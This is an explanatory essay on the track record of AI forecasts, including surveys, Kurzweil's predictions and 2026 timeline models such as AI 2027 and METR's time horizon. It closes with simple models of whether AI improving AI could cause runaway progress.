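In July 2020, Elon Musk told *The New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In May 2022, he wrote that he would be surprised if there were no AGI by 2029. In March 2024, he said that AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025. At Davos in January 2026, he said this would happen by the end of 2026, or in 2027 at the latest. In November 2026, he said that superintelligence had arrived.

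Musk's forecasts for 2025 failed, unless by "smarter" he meant better at some things, which AI already was long before he made them. His later forecasts are hard to judge because he has never set a test and now declares the result himself. But counting only hits and misses is unfair to him in one respect, because it ignores how close a forecast came. If AGI arrives by 2030, his date of 2025 will have been much closer than the typical AI researcher's answer in surveys at the time, which was decades later.

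### Ninety-five predictions

Selective quotation can make forecasters look more or less accurate than they were. To get a less selective sample, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database that two researchers had compiled by searching the literature systematically. It contained 257 statements made since 1950 about the future of AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

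Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If someone had dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he left the date unadjusted. He then separated people with relevant expertise, such as AI researchers and software developers, from journalists, writers and amateurs.

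The experts' dates often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was a date 16 to 25 years ahead, made in 21 of the 62 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). Armstrong and Sotala saw almost no difference between the two groups. The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed, most of them made before the slump in AI research in the 1980s and 1990s, had a similar spread.

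One explanation is that a date about twenty years off suits the forecaster, because it is near enough to make present work seem important but far enough away that nobody can refute it during the forecaster's career. The figures support this only modestly, since two thirds of the experts chose some other distance, and Armstrong and Sotala themselves call the experts' cluster weak evidence. The database also comes mostly from people who volunteered a date in print, and they may be more excitable than their colleagues. In the early 1970s Donald Michie surveyed dozens of computer scientists, most of whom thought that human-level AI was more than forty years away, but the database counts his whole survey as one prediction.

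Open forecasts resemble failed ones, which suggests that people were choosing dates in the same way in 1965 and in 2010. The open forecasts may still be right, because the same method can be wrong in one decade and right in another. A forecast made 16 to 25 years ahead pointed to the 1980s if written in 1965, but to between 2026 and 2035 if written in 2010, and those later dates no longer look foolish.

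The reasons for expecting experts to be bad at predicting human-level AI are more persuasive than the counts. Research on expert judgement has found that people become good at predicting when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this practice, but nobody has seen human-level AI arrive, so nobody has learned from earlier attempts to predict it.

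Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between grind and insight. People can estimate fairly well how long a task will take if it needs only money and steady work, but they can't predict when somebody will have a new idea. A forecaster who extends a hardware trend to a date for AI assumes, usually without argument, that only grind remains. Their example of an unpredictable insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was found in November 2026 with the help of an AI.

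A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), examined five well-known cases, starting with the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name. The conference organisers, who had no earlier project of this kind to judge by, thought that ten carefully chosen scientists could make a significant advance towards thinking machines in one summer.

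### Do people predict their own rescue?

Many people suspect that believers predict the singularity will arrive just early enough to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, whose observations prompted it. In its strict form, the law is that people expect AI to arrive right at the end of their own lives.

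Armstrong and Sotala tested this on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. They subtracted the expected year of death from the predicted year of AI, so a result near zero would fit the law. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of zero. About 17% would have done so if people had spread their dates evenly over the thirty years before and after their expected deaths, so the strict law has almost no support.

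This test does not rule out a looser claim, that people like to expect the predicted event within their lifetimes. A forecaster of 45 who picks a date twenty years away will probably live to see it, whether the motive is fear of death or just a preference for round, reachable numbers. Kurzweil fits the stereotype better than most, since he hopes to live indefinitely and would be 97 in 2045.

### How good is Kurzweil's record?

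Kurzweil deserves credit for making many dated predictions, which few futurists do. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019 and later years in detail. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded his own predictions for 2009. He judged 115 of the 147 entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", for a total of 86%, and he judged three wrong.

Other people gave Kurzweil much lower marks. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) divided his 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, graded them more harshly. In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported the results. The table also includes Kurzweil's own count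 from 2010. In each row, the remaining statements were partly correct or impossible to decide.

| Who marked the predictions | For the year | Statements | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, second count | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
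| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

In *futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu checked Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions and found 7% of them accurate, the lowest score of all.

Scorers disagree partly because they split sentences into predictions differently, and so counted 108, 147 or 172 predictions in the same chapter. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. If every part must be right, this counts as one failure. Splitting it in two adds a success for the claim about local roads, which took no foresight.

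Kurzweil's lenient reading of his own wording matters more. He predicted that computers would be commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery by 2009, and he marks this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. He also predicted that computer displays would project images directly onto the eyes. He counts that as correct because a few such displays existed, and he points out that he never said they would be common. He is lenient about timing too, since he counts things he expected to happen within a few more years as "essentially correct".

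In 2005 Ray Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010, becoming so small that they would be embedded in clothes and surroundings. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, by the journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum, points out that if smartphones and other small devices are enough to make this true, it was already true when he said it, because many of his listeners had such devices with them. A prediction read this loosely describes what already existed, so it is no longer a forecast.

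The critics' assessments of Kurzweil's predictions also have flaws. Some volunteers may not have known that a technology existed, and people who choose to grade a famous futurist may not be a neutral sample. None of the scorers weighted the predictions by difficulty. One of the best-rated statements about 2019 was that the human underclass would still be an issue, which many people would have guessed. Another was that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases still recorded almost everything they did, which was an insightful prediction in 1999. A percentage alone means little. In Luu's comparison with other forecasters, the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, largely by betting against other people's rash predictions.

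The most credible estimate is that between a third and a half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were correct. *Assessing Kurzweil* calls him an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at judging his own record. His twenty-year predictions were less accurate than his ten-year ones. The volunteers who graded his predictions for 2019 unanimously marked five as failures, all about virtual reality so convincing that people would often prefer it to physical company. He was generally better on software than on hardware or biology. Speech recognition and live machine translation worked by 2019, though they had matured only a few years earlier, while carbon nanotube chips were still far off.

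Kurzweil's worst forecasts concern ageing. In 2001 he said that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, which he now calls longevity escape velocity. By 2016 he expected this to happen in 2029, so the predicted date had slipped by 18 years in 15 years. Luu attributes the original mistake to generous rounding. Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year per year, when the real figure was about 0.3 for the world and 0.2 for the United States. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he also claimed in 2009 that technology could return him to a biological age of forty by 2024, but it did not.

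When his forecasts have been wrong, the dates have usually been too early. His record is a reason to trust his 2029 date for AI more than his dates for medicine, but not to trust either to the exact year.

### Who gains from an early date?

Rennie also asked what Kurzweil stood to gain. Kurzweil earned substantial speaking fees, and in 2010 the Singularity University, which he had co-founded, charged $15,000 for a nine-day course on accelerating technology and $25,000 for a ten-week one. Predictions of large changes within people's lifetimes help sell such talks and courses.

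The heads of AI companies have far more at stake, since forecasting an early date for AGI can help them attract investors and staff. Even a warning can serve this purpose. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reported that some people at a Vienna conference marking von Foerster's doomsday feared that talk of catastrophe had become an advertisement for the power of AI. Fisher and Severini quote a related accusation by the investor Marc Andreessen, who says that some executives who warn about AI want regulation that would protect them from new competitors. Andreessen invests in AI himself, so he also has an interest in the argument.

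It is reasonable to suspect forecasters of commercial motives, but those motives explain less than people think. Simon and Good had no AI product to sell in 1965, and their forecasts missed by more than those of most company heads are likely to. The non-experts in Armstrong and Sotala's sample predicted dates about as many years ahead as the experts, whose careers depended on the field. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress that outsiders often treat AGI as science fiction or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the big companies pursue it as "an entirely serious goal". People can sincerely hold beliefs they profit from, and sincere people are often overconfident.

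Forecasts are more useful to examine when the forecaster stands to lose something by being wrong. Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. The sum is small for both men, but the bet has written rules that will prevent Kurzweil from judging the result himself.

### Does a run of failures mean that the event is far off?

Until human-level AI exists, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong, whether human-level AI is two years away or two hundred. Expired forecasts therefore cannot show how far away it is. They also reveal only the predictions that were too early, because a prediction that is too late cannot be proved wrong until human-level AI arrives. Seven of the 95 predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's sample gave dates after 2100, and nobody can yet count any of them as a mistake.

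The failed forecasts justify a wider range of dates. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should greatly increase the uncertainty in any AI forecast, which means allowing for both earlier and later dates. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance of something that has never happened, based on the number of times it has failed to happen. Researchers have pursued human-level AI for the seventy years since the Dartmouth conference. If those years were the only evidence, the rule would give a chance of about 12% that it arrives in the next ten years. That is too low to announce a date with confidence, but much too high to dismiss the possibility. Evidence about what AI can now do should change the estimate considerably.

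Computer chess shows why evidence of technical progress matters more than the forecasters' record. In 1957 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty. Kurzweil predicted in his first book, published in 1990, that it would happen by 1998, and Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A sceptic in 1990 could have concluded from more than thirty years of disappointment that the machines were still a long way off. The playing strength of chess programs was a better guide. It had been rising steadily, and anyone could compare it with the champion's.

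## When do current forecasts expect the change, and on what evidence?

Most forecasts made in 2026 expect AI that matches people, or that can take over AI research, between 2027 and the early 2030s. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave much later dates, with a median of 2047 for one question and 2116 for another that sounds almost the same. Forecasters define the event differently, and some are announcing a goal rather than making a prediction.

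The detailed forecast with the earliest date comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) expects AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) tentatively projects from recent trends that AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. In early September 2026, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, was February 2033, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog.

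Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that it might completely fail (HotNews.ro, *The AI expert who made a grim forecast has changed his mind*, 2026). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) lists Anthropic head Dario Amodei's forecast for AGI as 2026 to 2027. Hassabis and Musk gave their dates earlier in 2026.

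| Forecaster | Event | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2026, or 2027 | Personal judgement |
| Amodei, 2025 | AGI | 2026–2027 | Personal judgement |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that replaces all human AI researchers | Probably 2027 | Several models, plus judgement |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Several models, plus judgement |
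| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company goal |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | AI completes months-long research projects | Mid-2028 | Extended trend |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | AGI | About 2030, possibly 2029 | Personal judgement |
| Metaculus users, September 2026 | AGI | February 2033 (median) | Pooled predictions |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 (median) | Survey of researchers |
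| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 (median) | Survey of researchers |

### How can one survey give both 2047 and 2116?

Since 2016, AI Impacts, the research group that reconstructed Kurzweil's calculation, has surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. It asks them when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without major disruption. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. It was 2047 in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents and was the first since ChatGPT's release.

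The survey also asks when machines could do any job better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, the median answer was 69 years later than the median answer for tasks. A consistent forecaster would date full automation of jobs no later than full automation of tasks, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks and a machine that can do every task can do every job. One likely reason for the gap is that the occupation question first makes people think about particular jobs, including one that they expect to be among the last to be automated.

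Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which the chance of success would reach 50%, and others for the chance of success within a given number of years. The second group generally gave later forecasts. Since rephrasing the question can shift the answers by decades, these opinions can't be very firm, and the medians deserve less trust than their precision suggests.

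Forecasts in earlier polls varied considerably with who answered. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013 about AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, an easier standard than AI Impacts uses. The overall median was 2040, but the median among the most cited AI researchers was 2050. People who had attended two Oxford conferences on AGI supplied 72 of the 170 responses. Their response rate was 65%, compared with 29% for the most cited researchers and 10% for a Greek professional association. The overall mean was 2081, later than the median because respondents could choose dates as late as 5000 but none before 2012.

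At a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop on AI, 41% of 123 people said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years. Enthusiasts are more likely to attend such conferences and answer such polls.

Some milestones have since arrived much earlier than the surveys predicted. In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to write a good high-school essay in about 2026, match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition for undergraduates in about 2050, and prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in about 2060. The essays came about three years early, and the mathematics milestones came decades early. The same respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but none could do so by then. The survey medians for all tasks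 combined could therefore be too late for AI that works at a computer, but about right or even too early for AI that also does physical jobs.

Another weakness of one-off surveys is that the median can move because different people replied. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids this by repeatedly surveying the same AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's eighth round covered AGI, AI's overall effect on society, and near-term progress on a benchmark run by the nonprofit METR. The benchmark forecasts can soon be checked against results. If some panellists repeatedly do better on such short-term questions, that will be a reason to prefer their long-term answers. No earlier survey of AI researchers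 could provide this evidence.

Metaculus also scores forecasts for accuracy, and its users can revise them whenever they like. Its best-known AGI question requires a system to pass a long Turing test, do well on written exams and programming problems, and, unusually, assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Because of that last requirement, a forecaster could expect AI to take over most office work in 2028 and still reasonably answer 2033.

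### METR's time horizon

Most forecasts for the next few years depend on a measure that METR introduced in March 2025. Models soon scored close to full marks on earlier AI tests, and the harder tests that followed used different scales. METR instead measured every task by the time a skilled person needs for it. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on three sets of tasks, mostly in software. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes tasks ranging from single steps that take a programmer a few seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

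METR then gives the same tasks to an AI model. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve of success rate against human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though the model itself may take ten minutes on each.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

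Simple arithmetic turns those two figures into a forecast. A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the 27-hour horizon. The horizon would need 2.6 doublings to reach that length (2^2.6 is about 6.2), which would take nine and a half months at 3.6 months per doubling. It would therefore reach a working month in September 2027. The table repeats the calculation for a working year of 2,000 hours and for a doubling time twice as long.

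| Doubling time | Horizon of one working month | Horizon of one working year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 7.2 months | June 2028 | August 2030 |

If the doubling time is twice as long, the wait is too, so the gap between the forecast dates grows with the length of the task. An error in the estimate of today's horizon matters less. If the true figure is 13.5 hours instead of 27, every date in the first row slips by only 3.6 months.

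Such errors can still be large, because METR has few tasks that take people days. METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and gave a best estimate of 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, and at the current pace models take more than a year to improve by that much.

It is harder to say whether the pace will last. For several years the horizon doubled about every seven months, and growth sped up from about 2024. Early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that the horizon was growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The post attributed the fast growth to AI companies' rapidly increasing spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from tasks with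 a clear measure of success. Companies can easily multiply that spending while it is a small part of their total, but not once it is a large part. By November the predicted slowdown had not appeared.

An AI with a month-long horizon would not be equivalent to an employee, because it would still fail half of its month-long tasks, and the tasks used to measure the horizon come with clear instructions and a definite way to check the result. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that METR's original paper had little to do with AGI and that people had misread it as a forecast of AGI within five years. The measure has gained influence anyway. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project describing the measure as the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

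### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional AI company month by month. The company's AI systems automate coding and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team started writing. The team knew that such a detailed story was unlikely to come true exactly, but thought that concrete hypotheses were more useful than vague ones.

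The calculations published with the scenario used METR's time horizon as a main input. They also required a starting horizon, a doubling time, and a guess at the horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers. They gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before, which affects the result more than anything else in the model. If every doubling takes five months, twenty doublings take 100 months. If the first takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, twenty doublings take 44 months, and even an infinite number take only 50. This is the hyperbolic growth described earlier, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

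In 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal criticised this assumption because it makes the starting horizon almost irrelevant. In the example above, if a forecast originally needs ten doublings, a starting horizon a thousand times shorter adds ten more. Those extra doublings add 50 months on the ordinary exponential curve but only 11 on the accelerating one. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

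Other critics doubted the whole scenario. Marcus dismissed it as fiction. According to HotNews.ro, Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, said that AI would need far more practical skill in messy real situations and that real-world inertia would delay any complete social change.

The AI 2027 team has revised its dates several times, in both directions. Isshiki's *AGI in 2031, ASI in 2034?* reported that the team's December 2025 model gave May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for that work. Newspapers took the new dates to mean that the team had pushed its forecast back by several years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since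 AI 2027* that their own median forecasts had shifted gradually. The model's website used Lifland's settings by default, and his dates were later than Kokotajlo's.

By April 2026, the forecast dates were moving closer again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

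In August the group relied less on time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. It preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The AI Futures Project gives Kokotajlo's estimates for a simple version of the model: AI made programmers twice as fast, an uplift of 2; the part of the uplift above 1 was doubling every five months; and an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. That part would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

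The forecast's weak point is its estimate of today's uplift. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a compromise between a survey of Anthropic staff, whose answers averaged 4, and a METR study's estimate of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to spring 2029. Kokotajlo's group also judged in August that AI progress had been running at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*.

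Three months later its members decided that progress was ahead of the scenario, mainly because a METR investigation inside Anthropic from August to October found that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI's contribution to the work. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

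They then tried several methods of forecasting an AI that could replace all human AI researchers:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gave July to September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027.
- Extending the speed-up that staff reported in surveys gave mid-2028.
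- Keeping only those runs of their main model that matched METR's finding gave a median of February 2027.

These methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because they all rely on data from one or two companies over a short period. A shared error would shift all their results together. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. Forecasters should respond to surprising evidence, but a three-year shift prompted largely by one report suggests that the next report could move the median again. If METR's lower figure of 1.3 is right, AI's contribution is only about 1.24-fold, and the evidence is much less surprising.

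Outsiders also have to take much of that report on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret what they had seen. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, agrees that dates should move earlier but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

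### How little a headline date can rest on

Some popular dates for the singularity come from a single trend. In 2022 Translated, a translation company in Rome, announced that its records showed the singularity approaching. The time professional translators spent correcting machine translations had fallen from about 3.5 seconds a word in 2015 to about 2 seconds. Correcting another person's translation takes about 1 second a word. News sites then reported that the singularity might arrive within the decade.

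A straight line through those figures falls by about 0.21 seconds a year and reaches 1 second in about 2027. But a quantity like this often falls by a constant percentage, because the easiest errors disappear first. In that case, the average would reach 1 second in late 2030. If the hardest sentences keep the average from falling below 1.5 seconds, it will never reach 1 second. All three curves fit the data closely.

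Even with the right curve, the translation data could only predict when editors will find machine translation as easy to correct as human translation. The company Translated thought this would be a good sign of AGI because language is central to human intelligence. Machines have since become excellent translators, and the same models can write software, but translation data could not have shown in 2022 that the two abilities would arrive together. METR's measure is much better because it covers many tasks and its scale continues past human performance on any one of them. It is still narrow, though less so, because most of its tasks are software tasks with answers that a computer can check.

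### Does success on checkable tasks carry over to other work?

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, as with a program that either runs or crashes. AI companies have concentrated on such tasks, and progress has been fastest there. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a recent acceleration on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

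METR included some tasks of that kind in its November tests. Models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's staff to use, and the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

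OpenAI's internal figures suggest how large the gap is in practice. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which they succeeded half the time was therefore probably two or three hours at most, about a tenth of the 27 hours that public models reached on METR's tasks. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

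In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses this and similar data from Google to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's real-world horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

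Naam is right about the level, but OpenAI's figures also show fast growth. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they completed a larger share of tasks twice as long, so the task length they could manage at a 23% success rate had more than doubled in seven months. If agents can handle tasks only a tenth as long in real work as on METR's benchmark, and both lengths double every 3.6 months, real work is only a year behind. If the length in real work doubles every seven months instead, the lag keeps growing, and agents can handle month-long tasks in ordinary research in about 2030 rather than 2027 or 2028.

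Some forecasters expect AI research to be automated before other kinds of work. Chan and colleagues point out that it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and takes place inside companies that know their own methods well. AI could therefore become very good at improving AI while remaining mediocre at law or management. But somebody also has to decide what is worth measuring, and METR's staff found nothing to use in that part of the job. Forecasts of 2027 and forecasts of the 2030s differ mostly over how much research depends on such judgement and how soon models will acquire it.

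### Why an AGI date is not a singularity date

None of the dates in the first table is for the singularity itself. Mowshowitz separates several events that people treat as one when they discuss timelines, including the arrival of an AI with a given ability, its first effects on the physical world, AI taking over AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Years could pass between any two of these events.

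Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents how soon superintelligence would follow if human-level AI existed. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that it would follow within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. The most cited researchers gave 5% and 50%. Kurzweil leaves 16 years between his two dates, while the AI Futures Project expects the later steps to follow quickly once AI can do the research.

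Superintelligence might not transform the world immediately either. Chan and colleagues take an intelligence explosion seriously, but they accept that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time.

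## Could AI that improves AI cause runaway progress?

AI that improves AI could cause runaway progress if AI systems can do nearly all of the research and each improvement adds research power faster than the remaining improvements become harder to find. The main estimates lean towards runaway progress, but they are rough, and most leave out the computing power that experiments need. By autumn 2026 AI was speeding up AI research, but nobody had shown that the process could keep accelerating on its own.

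Recursive self-improvement is the current name for the loop that Good described in 1965. Older technologies have similar loops. Engineers design new chips with software that runs on existing ones, so faster chips speed up the calculations in chip design. Chan and colleagues argue that AI could be different because it replaces people on a growing share of the work. An AI system could eventually take over the chip designers' jobs as well.

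AI can speed up its own development by improving hardware or software. Hardware improvements usually take years because companies have to build the factories and production lines. Software improvements can be used immediately in the research that produced them. Most recent work therefore concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates dramatically while the amount of computing hardware stays roughly constant.

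Such an explosion would start with a very large workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models write) a day. An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person one working day. OpenAI's computers could therefore do the work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading AI companies employ thousands. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

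### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a simple model of the loop, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses as a starting point. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI programs take over the research behind this progress. After the first two-year doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point computers become infinitely fast.

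Solomonoff's model assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thinking, but chip companies have needed more and more researchers to keep up the pace. The table shows how his four-year figure changes if each doubling needs more thinking than the one before.

| Thinking needed, compared with the previous doubling | Years per doubling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | Infinite speed after 4 years |
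| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 … | Infinite speed after 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | Steady exponential growth |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 … | Growth slows down |

Whether progress runs away depends on whether the difficulty of improving AI grows faster than the AI researchers' speed. The model also treats thinking as the only part of the work that takes time, but a chip factory takes years to build however fast its designers think. Later models account for both the growing difficulty and these delays.

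### The equation behind the modern debate

Current models borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity across an economy. Applied to AI, it reads:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. The simplest measure of quality is efficiency, so A doubles when a program needs half as much computing power for the same result. E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding labour speeds up progress. It equals 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and is less than 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves.

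Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, E^λ ÷ A^β. While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β).

Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. When software quality doubles, the extra labour multiplies research power by 2^0.8, or 1.74, and the growing difficulty divides it by 2^0.5, or 1.41. Progress therefore speeds up by 23%, and the next doubling arrives sooner. If the two exponents swap values, progress slows by 19% with each doubling.

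Researchers summarise this as the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Software improves at a rising percentage rate if r is above 1, a constant rate (exponential growth) if r is exactly 1, and a falling rate if r is below 1. Solomonoff's model has a λ of 1 and a β of zero, which is the most explosive case because ideas never get harder to find.

Ord also uses the letter r, but for the whole exponent on A in the automated version of the equation, which is 1 + λ − β. This exponent and the ratio λ/β both pass 1 where λ equals β, but elsewhere they usually differ. In the example above, the ratio is 1.6 and Ord's exponent is 1.3. Below, r always means the ratio.

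The equation describes AI researchers becoming more numerous, with a result Ord calls a labour explosion, but fails to account for them becoming more intelligent. It could therefore underestimate the effect of better AI, since a very large number of mediocre researchers might never match one genius. But intelligence may have been growing more slowly than efficiency, which would make the true r lower.

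### How large is r?

The most widely used estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language processing. They then compared the growth in papers with earlier estimates of how quickly software in each field had become more efficient. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would be enough for an explosion.

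These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two fields, so the data are compatible with progress either accelerating sharply or fading.

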